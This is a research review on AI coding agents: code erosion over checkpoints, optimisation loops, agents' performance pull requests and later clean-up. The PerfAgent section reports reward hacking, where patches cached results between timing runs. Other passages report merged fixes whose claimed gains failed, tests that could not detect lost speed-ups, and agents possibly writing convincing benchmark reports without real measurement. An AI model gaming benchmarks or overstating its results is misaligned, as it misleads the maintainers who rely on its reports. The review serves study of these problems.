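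In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function of 38 lines with a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. It never moved the repeated steps into a shared function.

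Newer models did not always write cleaner code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

This decay happened without benchmark ratcheting, so when an optimisation run leaves code more tangled, some of the damage may come from the way agents edit. The experiment does not show how much. Its agents were adding features, which normally makes a program more complex, whereas an agent speeding up existing code can leave the features unchanged and may even delete code.

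### How the agents' code compared with human code

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
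| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The rates of decline are difficult to compare because a step for an agent is a new set of requirements, while a step for a human repository is the interval between two sampled commits, which may contain much more or much less work. The human rates are also medians.

Erosion is 0.34 higher in the agents' code than in the human repositories. A problem has 5.4 checkpoints on average, so at 0.0264 per step erosion would rise by only about 0.12 between the first and the last. Most of the gap must therefore come from the first checkpoint, where the agents wrote fairly eroded code before they had anything to extend.

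The verbosity comparison somewhat favours the human repositories, because the researchers based their 137 patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. High verbosity can also be a deliberate choice. The machine-learning library Transformers scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because its developers keep a separate copy of similar code for each model.

Erosion was a poor predictor of how these agents did at the next checkpoint. Its correlation was −0.018 with the share of tests passed there and 0.167 with the checkpoint's cost. The number of lines in the program was a better predictor of both. Longer programs tended to be followed by a lower share of tests passed (−0.212) and a higher cost (0.502). Changing the complexity cut-off to 8 or 12, or changing how much a function's length counts, made little difference. These results do not show how easily a person could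 have worked on the code.

### Asking for cleaner code

In the main experiment, Orlanski and colleagues told the agents that they only needed to satisfy the specification. They also tried an "anti-slop" prompt on three models, instructing the agent to group related functions, avoid very large ones, and avoid habits such as heavy nesting and needless error checks.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully solved | Cost per checkpoint |
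|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

The prompt made a large difference. With it, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged less erosion than the human repositories, and GPT-5.5 came close to them on verbosity. Much of the gap between agents and people in the main comparison may therefore exist because the agents' instructions gave them no reason to write tidy code.

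The prompt did less to stop the decline. The code started out better but usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next, as it had under the basic prompt. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish. Another prompt, which told the agent to plan before coding and refactor afterwards, had a similar but smaller effect. One explanation is that an agent can easily follow advice about structure when designing a program from scratch, but finds it harder when the quickest way to add a feature is to add another branch to an existing function.

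The anti-slop prompt made the code cleaner but may also have made it less correct. GPT-5.5 fully solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the basic prompt and 18 with the anti-slop prompt. A checkpoint counts as fully solved only if the program also passes every test from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can prevent all later checkpoints in the same problem from counting. Each prompt was run only once, so part of the difference may be luck.

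### Good style and weaker structure

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' code with code that human developers had written for the same projects. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of an open-source Python project, and the goal is to match the behaviour of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. The researchers tested 20 models from eight companies, including several versions of Claude Opus and GLM-5.

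On the tasks that the agents solved, code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, which checks style issues such as line length and naming. Code from all 20 scored worse than the human code on the Maintainability Index. The agents also changed fewer lines than the human developers did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the extra human lines went into improving the code's structure.

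Another possible explanation is that the programming agent was told to make only necessary changes and not to go beyond the requirements. The human developers had no such limit and had several months to reorganise the code as well as add features. An agent that obeyed its instructions would produce a smaller change and leave old structural problems in place. The comparison also counts how often each side scored better on the index, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. The index is itself a doubtful guide to maintainability.

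The main score in *SWE-CI* takes a different approach and judges code by how well the agent can keep extending it. After each round *i*, the researchers calculate *a*ᵢ, the share of the gap between the old and new versions that the agent has closed, as measured by tests. It is negative if the agent has broken more than it has fixed. The score over all *N* rounds is a weighted average:

score = (γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γᴺ*a*ₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

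When γ is above 1, later rounds count more. Suppose one agent closes 50%, 70% and 70% of the gap over three rounds, and another closes 30%, 60% and 90%. With γ = 1 the first agent leads by 0.63 to 0.60, but with γ = 2 the second leads by 0.73 to 0.67. As Chen and colleagues raised γ, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen moved up the ranking, while those from MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek moved down.

Unlike a count of branches, this score reflects how hard the code is to change, since code that is hard to change should slow an agent down in later rounds. But an agent may also slow down because it has done the easy work first or is not capable enough for the rest, and the score does not separate these causes from poor code.

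Most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of their tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of theirs.

### Fast patches that break things

Correctness can also go unmeasured if the loop does not run the tests. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback that an optimising agent received, and in some runs left out the tests. The agent, running GPT-5.1, worked on two sets of about 100 tasks each, GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite. Each task comes from a real Python project and includes an optimisation by a human expert. The agent submitted up to five versions of its patch, and the system kept the fastest version that passed whatever checks it ran.

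| Feedback after each attempt | GSO: correct | GSO: matched the expert | SWE-fficiency-Lite: correct | SWE-fficiency-Lite: matched the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timings | 91.2% | 29.4% | 80% | 46% |
| Timings and tests | 96.1% | 20.6% | 93% | 46% |
| Timings and profiler | 95.1% | 34.4% | 83% | 57% |
| All three | 96.1% | 39.2% | 90% | 74% |

To match the expert, a patch had to be correct and achieve at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. These figures exclude patches that the researchers identified as benchmark gaming.

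When the agent received only timings, a fifth of its final patches for SWE-fficiency-Lite failed the benchmark's correctness tests. Giving it test results as well reduced that to 7%. On GSO, however, the test results also reduced the share of patches that matched the expert, perhaps because the agent became more cautious or used its budget on repairs. Adding the profiler raised that share above its level with timings alone.

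The results do not suggest that repeated optimisation caused the failures. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent that ran the same model without this loop, produced correct patches for 88.2% of GSO tasks and 82% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks. Correctness was about the same with up to five rounds of selection on timings. The comparison is rough, because the two agents used different software and either could choose to run tests.

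Gains on the supplied workload did not always carry over to other workloads. GSO also times each patch on hidden workloads, which Deng and colleagues give as the reason for its lower scores. Difficulty probably contributes too, since the typical expert patch changes 140 lines in GSO, compared with 20 in SWE-fficiency-Lite, and GSO more often requires changes to code in languages such as C.

The loop also encouraged benchmark gaming. In an early version of the timings-only experiment, 18 of the 100 patches for SWE-fficiency-Lite were hacks, and 14 of those hacks stored results or other data between repeated timing runs so that later runs had little to do. When the researchers changed the script to time only the first run, the hacks fell to 3.

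### Edits with no measurable gain

An optimisation that makes code harder to read can be worthwhile only if it saves time. In *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) tested how often models' optimisations produce a gain distinguishable from measurement noise.

They took 102 expert optimisations from the Python data libraries pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. For each, they wrote performance tests that vary conditions such as the size and type of the data, typically in six combinations. They repeated the measurements in several fresh copies of the software environment until the average was stable, and counted a change only if it was at least twice as large as the noise.

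By this standard, the experts made the code faster in 93.1% of the tasks. The six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved only sparse and inconsistent gains in speed and almost never reduced memory use. Letting some of them explore the project and revise their work over as many as 50 steps made their patches correct much more often but did not increase the gains in speed.

These models could not see the performance tests, so they were not in a benchmark loop. Deng and colleagues' agent received a timing after every attempt, and its average speed-up on GSO rose from 2.5 times after the first attempt to 6.4 times after the fifth. The two sets of tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the speed-up agents achieve depends on measurement. A team that accepts an agent's optimisations without timing them may be adding complexity without making the code faster.

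Older models had similar difficulty even when they could run performance tests. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet, on tasks with an average of 265 workloads each. Every combination of model and agent software made the programs 3% to 10% faster overall, but all did worse than the experts on the paper's main comparison. They were also less successful than the experts at balancing gains on some workloads against losses on others.

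### The comparison that is still missing

None of these six experiments both varies how strongly code is selected for speed and measures how readable or maintainable it becomes. Peng and colleagues compared one to four rounds of feedback on SciMark2 and found that the gains levelled off after the third, but they reported only performance for those runs. Deng and colleagues recorded speed and correctness over five attempts. Orlanski and colleagues measured structure at every checkpoint but had no speed target.

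A direct test would run the same agent on the same program, with the same request for speed, in two loops that differ only in which edits they keep. One loop would keep every edit that passed the tests, and the other would keep only those that also improved the score. Both would stop after the same number of kept edits. Programmers who did not know which loop had produced the code would then rate it or try to change it. In the model of kept edits, the loop that used only the tests would measure the drift μ, and the difference between the two loops would measure what selection adds.

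Such an experiment could be small. With the illustrative values used earlier, a correlation of −0.3 between speed and quality would leave the two loops about 22 units apart after 90 kept edits, while individual runs would vary by about 9 units. Five runs of each loop would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the correlation were only −0.1, the gap would be about 7 units and the experiment would need around 30 runs of each loop. Errors in rating the code would increase the number of runs needed in both cases.

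Much of the software needed already exists. Peng and colleagues' system keeps every rewrite that passes the tests, so it could serve as the second loop. Adding a speed condition to its acceptance rule would turn it into the first loop.

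## What public repositories show about agents' performance changes

Agents have submitted well over a thousand performance changes to open-source projects on GitHub as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Human maintainers review each pull request and then merge or decline it, whether or not anyone has run a benchmark.

### How agents' changes compare with people's

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of performance changes by agents and people. Peng also led the SysLLMatic experiment. The researchers collected pull requests opened between December 2024 and June 2026 in 2,807 repositories, each with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Among 1.6 million requests, they found 1,356 performance changes submitted by agents, of which 1,130 passed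 their quality filters. For each week, they randomly selected as many performance changes by people as by agents, leaving out people's requests that showed signs of AI help.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge | 5.0 hours | 19.2 hours |
| Median lines added and deleted | 130.5 | 81 |
| Median growth in average file length | 1.70% | 0.87% |
| Reported some evidence of the gain | 82.3% | 80.6% |
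| Of those, relied mainly on a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those, relied mainly on reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |

The two groups used much the same techniques. About a third of each group's changes concerned memory use and data layout, and about a fifth switched to a better algorithm. Cyclomatic complexity changed by similar amounts in both groups. The agents' extra growth in file length was concentrated in changes to build systems and to network and database access. Peng and colleagues point out that these counts do not capture readability or duplication.

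The benchmark percentages apply only to requests that reported evidence. About 37% of all the agents' requests and 46% of all the people's relied mainly on a benchmark. Neither group said much about drawbacks. Caching, for example, saves time by storing results, which usually takes memory. Of 96 caching or buffering requests that reported a gain in speed or data transfer, only 17 also reported that memory use had got worse, although memory use is easy to measure. The researchers did not count how often anyone mentioned that a change made code harder to read.

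### Loop techniques and the readability constraint

*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the pilot for this comparison, covered 324 requests by agents and 83 by people. Loop techniques, such as the unrolling described earlier, appeared in 0.7% of the agents' requests and none of the people's. The researchers noted that people often avoid these techniques because they make code harder to read and maintain and are easy to get wrong. They suggested that such constraints "do not apply in the same way to AI agents", which could therefore explore optimisations that people neglect.

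The numbers give this idea little support. A share of 0.7% is about two requests, and if people used loop techniques at the same rate, a sample of 83 would have a better than even chance of containing none. In the larger study, loop techniques were again the rarest category, with four requests by agents. The researchers also made their suggestion tentatively, writing that the constraints "may affect agentic workflows differently".

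The risk of error applies to agents, since the loop that GPT-4o unrolled in SciMark2 gave wrong intermediate results. Readability still matters in these projects because people review the changes, though it might matter less if no person had to work on the code. Unrolling loops in the source code may also bring little gain, because many compilers already do it automatically.

### Why maintainers merge fewer of the agents' changes

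The gap between 54.4% and 73.3% does not show that the agents' code was worse. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all from Devin, and 953 by people in the same five repositories, covering every kind of work. Projects merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the people's, but many of the people could merge their own work. People's requests that nobody else had approved were still merged 61% of the time, usually by their author. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

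Reviewers approved 35% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 53% of human developers', but the code was not always the reason. In the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it described as duplicating results in a prompt. The request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

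Qi and colleagues manually confirmed 1,262 performance fixes that six agents had submitted to 582 repositories by October 2025. Of the 1,105 that had been accepted or rejected, 57% were accepted. The best predictor of acceptance was how often the project had merged agents' earlier pull requests. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The researchers detected no link between acceptance and the presence of tests, and fixes with a reported measurement were accepted no more often than the rest.

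### Selection by merge and selection by score

Unlike a benchmark loop, a maintainer can accept a change without a score because the description sounds right, the tests pass or the submitter has been reliable before. Only 11% of the fixes that Qi and colleagues studied included a performance test or benchmark, and reviewers asked for a measurement in 3% of the rejected ones. Some agents may have run benchmarks without including them, but many of the fixes contain no evidence that anyone measured the gain.

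When changes are kept because they were merged, not because they improved a benchmark score, the main risk is therefore that the project takes on extra code without getting faster. A ratchet at least makes the program faster on the benchmark if the timing is reliable.

One of the merged fixes did this. Codex changed 19 lines of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, so that zooming would reuse stored frequency data. The project's owner merged the change four minutes after opening it. A simplified version in Python has the same flaw:

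```python
class Spectrogram:
    def __init__(self):
        self.source = None

    def frequencies(self, audio):
        if self.source is not audio:
            self.result = analyse(audio)
        return self.result
```

The function is supposed to analyse each recording once. But `self.source` starts as `None` and no line changes it, so the function repeats the analysis on every call. The output is still correct, so tests of it will pass. A benchmark that called the function twice on the same recording would show no gain, and an optimisation loop would revert the edit unless timing noise looked like a gain. If the edit is merged, later programmers have to read caching code that does nothing.

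Qi and colleagues tested how often merged fixes work by building the code from before and after 30 of them and comparing resource use at three workload sizes. A fix passed if, on the largest workload, it reliably reduced resource use by at least 5% and matched any figure claimed in its description.

| Result on the largest workload | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the gain | 18 |
| Improved, but by less than claimed | 3 |
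| No reliable gain of 5% or more | 6 |
| Got worse | 3 |

Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed the program's behaviour in a way their descriptions did not mention. A fix to the Java library java-util replaced a one-by-one search through a small table with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range. The new version was 4.8 times faster on 600 keys but 9% slower on four, the number in the fix's own test. It could also fail to find a key if the keys had arrived in descending order, a fault the project later repaired.

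The tests that came with the fixes often did not check the performance gain. Of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so those tests would still pass if the improvement were lost. A test that Copilot wrote for the build tool rsbuild allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code did in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the code could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

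The researchers chose these 30 fixes because they included a test change and could run without a network or database. This favoured small fixes whose gains vanish easily, so the failure rate may be lower among merged fixes in general. However, Qi and colleagues cite a similar result from *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025), where about a third of the plausible patches that language models wrote for 65 Java tasks had no measurable gain.

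Rejected fixes often failed as well. The researchers re-ran 23 that had reported a measurement, and only 6 of the claims held up. They used a different procedure and standard for these, so comparing the two results does not show whether reviewers can tell working fixes from useless ones.

### What reviewers accept and reject

Reviewers can see how code is written, which a benchmark doesn't measure, so their merge decisions could favour readable changes. The best evidence for this is that deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes than in rejected ones. Qi and colleagues calculated this share by dividing deleted lines by the total of added and deleted lines, so a fix that adds 32 lines and deletes 30 scores 0.48, and one that only adds code scores 0. The share was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones, and the difference also appeared when they compared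 fixes by the same agent or within the same project.

They then gave Claude Opus 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and project, and hid the outcomes. The model rated the merged fix easier to read and trust in 31 pairs, and in 25 it rated the rejected fix as adding more machinery, such as new caches and helper modules. None of the other studies links readability to acceptance as closely, but this evidence is indirect because the model's judgments may differ from a maintainer's. Some merged fixes may also have been tidied during review, after the maintainer first saw them, and the model's training data may have included the outcomes.

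In a few discussions, maintainers weigh such things openly. In GitButler, a tool for managing code changes, Copilot proposed a fix that added a caching service with 14 methods. The maintainer closed it within 90 minutes, pointing out that the project's query system already had caching. In Microsoft's ASP.NET Core, a maintainer noted that no benchmark covered the code Copilot had changed, but accepted the fix anyway, partly because it looked "straightforward to review".

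Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the 480 rejections. The most common stated reasons were inactivity (9%), a bug or slowdown (8%), an unwanted design (6%) and doubt about the gain (6%). Over a third of the rejected fixes were closed within a day without any person commenting.

Studies of rejected requests of all kinds report equally little about readability. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 545 rejected requests by agents and 109 by people. They attributed one of the agents' rejections to needless complexity and eight to excessive size, and had no category for readability. Reviewers objected to poor design in 0.9% of the agents' requests and 5.5% of the people's. But about two thirds of all the requests were closed without explanation, so these figures are weak evidence of how often reviewers disliked the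 code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes 22% of 600 rejections to problems with the code itself.

In *How Do Agentic AI Systems Deal With Software Energy Concerns?*, Mitul, Opu and colleagues (2025) examined 216 energy-related pull requests by agents and concluded that maintainers accepted optimisations less often "largely due to their negative impact on maintainability". They inferred this from the larger size of the optimisation requests and from an earlier finding by Cruz and colleagues that energy-saving commits reduce maintainability, not from reviewers' stated reasons. A large request may be rejected simply because it takes longer to check.

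In *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*, Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025) found that projects declined 36.5% of agents' performance pull requests, against 22.7% of their other pull requests. Projects declined user interface changes especially often and low-level changes, such as those to compilers, much less often. If obscure code were the main reason for rejection, low-level changes might be expected to be declined most often. However, Codex wrote over 90% of the low-level changes, and its pull requests usually come from the accounts of users who can merge them themselves, so the difference may reflect who submitted the code.

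### Hidden agents, private code and changing tools

All these studies identify agents by visible signs such as account names, branch names and notes in the description. If a person runs an optimisation loop and submits the result under their own name, as Lütke did for Liquid, the studies would probably not count the change as an agent's. Their samples may therefore miss many changes produced by benchmark ratcheting, or classify some as human.

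Labelling a request as an agent's work may also affect whether it is merged. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at code that sets up servers and other computing resources. Within the same repositories, maintainers merged requests from openly labelled agents less often for nearly every type of change, but this was not true of requests with undisclosed agent work. Reviewers may be harder on known agents, or people may check an agent's work more carefully before submitting it as their own.

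The performance samples come mostly from public projects with at least 100 stars. A company may have better records of how its software runs in practice, and its reviewers can ask a colleague to explain a change. It may also face more pressure to accept a speed-up that lowers its computing bill. The studies can't show which of these differences matters more.

Projects sometimes reverse changes after merging them. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests of all kinds for 90 days and found that projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. The study identifies reversals from commit messages, so it misses code that someone rewrote without saying so. A change can also survive for 90 days because nobody has needed to touch it, in which case its readability has not yet mattered.

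Agents' reliance on benchmarks grew considerably while the researchers were collecting data. In the second quarter of 2025, 31.6% of agents' requests with evidence relied mainly on a benchmark, compared with 49.4% of people's. A year later the figures were 60.1% and 58.7%, so the agents' overall figure of 46.1% is too high for the early agents and too low for the recent ones. Peng and colleagues, who did not re-run the benchmarks, warn that agents may have learned to write convincing benchmark reports without measuring any better.

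The dates also limit what these records can show about ratcheting. The fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* were made before Karpathy published his loop in March 2026, and the larger comparison ended less than three months afterwards.

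## Whether later models can clean up the code

If a ratcheting run leaves obscure code, the damage may be temporary. Models have improved quickly, so a team could keep the fast code and have a better model restructure it in a year. That plan works only if the obscure code does little harm in the meantime and the clean-up succeeds.

### The case for waiting

Different people have made separate parts of the argument that later models can clean up the code, and one part concerns price. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 170 large refactoring tasks from real projects that required changes to 11.5 files on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38.8% of them at an average cost of $4.77 per task, and the open-weight model GLM-5 completed 36.5% at $0.24. If prices keep falling and models keep improving, the same clean-up will cost less next year and be more likely to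 work.

Models may also need readable code less than people do. Peng and colleagues tentatively suggested this when they found agents using loop techniques that programmers tend to avoid. Madeyski (2026), cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), hypothesises more specifically that clean code helps mid-range models but not the strongest ones. If that is right, messy code becomes less of a problem with each new generation of models. In *SlopCodeBench*, too, tangled structure hardly predicted how well agents did at the next checkpoint.

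The argument's most radical claim is that nobody will need to clean up the code. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, an essay that does not share this view, sums it up in the slogan "source code is the new assembly code". Programmers once wrote assembly, the low-level language closest to a processor's own instructions. Compilers now produce those instructions, and hardly anyone reads them. In the same way, a team could maintain only a module's specification, tests and benchmark, and have a model rewrite the module from them whenever it needed to change. Agents can already write large programs to a specification. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a team of agents that built a 100,000-line C compiler that can compile the Linux kernel.

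Luu comes close to this position in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, and is "very comfortable shipping code without human review" if the testing is heavy enough. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a small processor company that did not review code by default. About 1,000 machines there generated and ran tests around the clock for about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu does not discuss postponing clean-up, but if nobody reviews the code, there is less reason to keep it readable for reviewers.

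Waiting can also avoid wasted work. Teams delete a lot of code, and any effort spent tidying that code is lost. A clean-up during an optimisation run may not last, since the agent's next edits can make the code obscure again.

### A cost comparison

Suppose that cleaning up a module costs $200 now or $50 in a year, and that people and agents will make 40 edits to it in between. If the mess makes each edit more expensive, the total cost of waiting is

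later price of the clean-up + number of edits × extra cost per edit

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Clean up now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The mess adds $3 to each edit | $200 | $50 + 40 × $3 = $170 |
| The mess adds $5 to each edit | $200 | $50 + 40 × $5 = $250 |
| It adds $5, but there is an even chance that the team deletes the module before anyone edits it | $200 | ½ × $250 = $125 |
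| It adds $3, but $180 of the price is human review, which does not get cheaper | $200 | $185 + 40 × $3 = $305 |

In the first two rows, the break-even point is $3.75 per edit. In the last row, better models reduce only their own share of the clean-up price, from $20 to $5. Waiting then saves $15, and an extra cost of 38 cents per edit would cancel that saving.

The example also assumes that the cost of the clean-up does not rise with delay. If each of the 40 edits builds on the obscure code and adds $2 to that cost, waiting costs $80 more, and the $170 in the first row becomes $250.

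A team can estimate how much work a clean-up would take now by trying one on part of the module, and can guess the number of edits from the module's history. The work a clean-up would take in a year is hard to estimate because it depends on models that don't exist yet. The extra work per edit is also hard to estimate, because the relevant experiments used code that was messy for reasons other than optimisation.

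### Whether messy code hinders models

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* tested whether models make more mistakes on unhealthy code, using 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines from programming contests. Half were healthy, with a CodeHealth score of 9 or more. The researchers asked five mid-sized models to refactor every program for maintainability, then ran each program's tests to see whether it still behaved correctly. They also gave 1,000 of the programs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, both directly and through Claude Code.

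| | Healthy programs that still passed their tests | Other programs that still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| GLM-4 | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 94.8% |

The mid-sized models were 15% to 30% less likely to break a healthy program than an unhealthy one. For Sonnet and Claude Code the difference was not statistically significant, which fits Madeyski's hypothesis. But with only 1,000 programs, the researchers could have missed a real effect. Sonnet's results are compatible with anything from 39% fewer failures on healthy code to 12% more.

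Two of the paper's four authors work at CodeScene, which would benefit if companies used its metric to prepare their code for AI. The score also predicted results for individual programs poorly. Even when combined with program length and a measure of the model's uncertainty, it distinguished refactorings that passed from those that failed only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55.

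Gilboy's *Does Working with Bad Code Make Agents Worse?* describes a small trial at Sourcery, which sells automated code review and so also has an interest in the answer. Gilboy prepared nine programming tasks and had a language model make the starting code worse five times without changing its behaviour. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI then attempted the tasks. They succeeded 81.9% of the time when no function in the starting code had a cyclomatic complexity above 9, and 56.2% of the time otherwise.

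That drop, though large, rests on few trials. The overall success rate was 80.9%, so only about 4% of the trials can have started above the cut-off. Gilboy found no significant linear relationship between maximum complexity and success, and neither average complexity nor the number of code smells predicted success. The agent and the task mattered more than the quality of the code.

Random variable names made no difference in Gilboy's early experiments, because the agents could still find the right code by searching. Names may matter more when a model has to work out what code is for. When Le and colleagues (2025) replaced meaningful names with uninformative ones, GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising code fell from 87.3% to 58.7%.

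SonarSource, another company that sells code-analysis software, ran a more controlled test. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) prepared a clean and a messy version of each of six codebases by having agents either degrade clean code or fix the faults that SonarSource's analyser had found. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed about as many of the hidden tests on messy code (92.1%) as on clean code (91.3%). Clean code did make the work slightly cheaper, since the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens and made 34% fewer return visits to files it had already edited.

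The effect of the clean-up varied widely between tasks. In one library, two functions, each several hundred lines long, selected the action for every possible instruction. After agents split them into named helpers, Claude Code used 35% fewer input tokens to add a feature to the library, because it could search for the place to edit. In another project, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and Claude Code used 8% more tokens.

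Messy code also takes more tokens to review. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran five agents, four to review and one to make fixes, on 465 pull requests written by other agents, and repeated this with three models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Each additional CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, with the smallest reduction for Sonnet 5. The agents used 22% to 35% fewer tokens on a typical healthy file than on a typical unhealthy one. The association disappeared once the researchers accounted for file size, so the agents may have used more tokens on unhealthy files because those files were longer. One of the authors works at CodeScene.

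If token use depends on code length, much of the obscurity that optimisation introduces will require few extra tokens. The fast version of `seconds` is only a few lines longer than the clear one, and a model can quickly work out where the constant 1933008 comes from. Duplicated fast paths use more tokens, because an agent has to read and update every copy.

These results allow a rough estimate of the extra cost per edit. If working on clean code takes 7.1% fewer tokens, messy code takes about 7.6% more, which would add 38 cents to an edit that costs $5 in tokens. That is about the break-even point in the last row of the cost comparison, but a tenth of the $3.75 break-even point in the first two rows. If an engineer earns $90 an hour, two and a half minutes spent trying to understand the code costs $3.75. Whether waiting saves money therefore depends much more on how much time people spend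 with the code, and on how many mistakes it causes, than on token costs.

All of these experiments measured single tasks, but the effect of messy code could build up over many edits. Thillen and colleagues mention a project in which agents building a web browser made fast progress, then stalled because they could not extend their own code. This single case is not enough to separate the effect of the code's condition from the difficulty of building a browser.

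### Whether models can do the clean-up

Agents rarely clean up code to make it clearer, and when they do, the usual metrics tend to get worse. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, searched 1.38 million commits by coding agents for words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found them in only 0.3%. They then measured Python code before and after each of 403 commits. The Maintainability Index fell in 56.1% of these commits. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in 9.7%.

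The typical change was small, with a median fall in the index of only 0.12 points and a median change in complexity of zero. Some commits also mixed readability work with other changes, such as new features, which would add complexity.

The metrics can also penalise a change that makes code clearer. Here is one way to clean up the fast version of `seconds`:

```python
ZERO = ord("0")

def two_digits(text, start):
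    return (text[start] - ZERO) * 10 + text[start + 1] - ZERO

def seconds(stamp):
    if len(stamp) == 8:
        return (two_digits(stamp, 0) * 3600
                + two_digits(stamp, 3) * 60
                + two_digits(stamp, 6))
    hours, minutes, secs = stamp.split(b":")
    return int(hours) * 3600 + int(minutes) * 60 + int(secs)
```

The unexplained constant is gone, and a reader can see where each pair of digits comes from. But the code has grown from 6 lines to 10, which by itself lowers the Maintainability Index by almost 5 points, and the new helper raises total cyclomatic complexity from 2 to 3. Horikawa and colleagues would have counted this clean-up as a deterioration on both measures.

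In a sample of the agents' commits, 42% dealt with complicated logic and 24% with missing or poor documentation. One commit replaced hand-written text handling and its error checks with a single call to a standard function, which is easier to read. The study shows that agents' readability commits seldom simplify structure, but because no one rated the code, it doesn't show how often people would find the result clearer.

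Other tests set a clearer goal. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Sonnet 4.5 raised the CodeHealth score of 69% of the unhealthy programs without breaking their tests. When run through Claude Code, the same model did so for only 25%, because it mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout. Such small changes also help to explain why it broke so few programs when run this way.

Thillen and colleagues tested how well agents carry out a clean-up separately from how well they decide what to clean up, using 100 large refactorings that developers had made in open-source projects. When agents received a detailed description of the change, the best scored 69.6% on a measure that combined passing the tests with matching the developers' restructuring. When agents were told only which area needed work, none reached 8%. A team that leaves the clean-up entirely to a model would be in the second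 situation. But agents got no credit for a different restructuring that was just as good, so the low scores partly reflect differences in taste.

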